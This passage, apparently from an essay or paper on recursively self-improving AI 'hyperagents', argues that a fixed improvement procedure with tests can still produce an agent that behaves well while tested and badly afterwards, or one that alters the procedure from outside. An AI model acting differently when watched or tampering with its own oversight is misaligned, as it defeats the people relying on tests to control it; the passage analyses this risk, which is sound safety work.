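This argument holds as long as the fixed procedure stays fixed and its tests detect the failures that matter. The procedure can still produce an agent that behaves well during the tests and badly afterwards, or one that changes the procedure from outside, as the robot could with a device plugged into its programming port. Designers also have a reason to give up the fixed part, because it limits how fast the system can improve. Once a system such as a hyperagent can edit the way it generates improvements, each edit affects every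 later version, and a better score on the next few hundred tasks is weak evidence of how those versions will behave.
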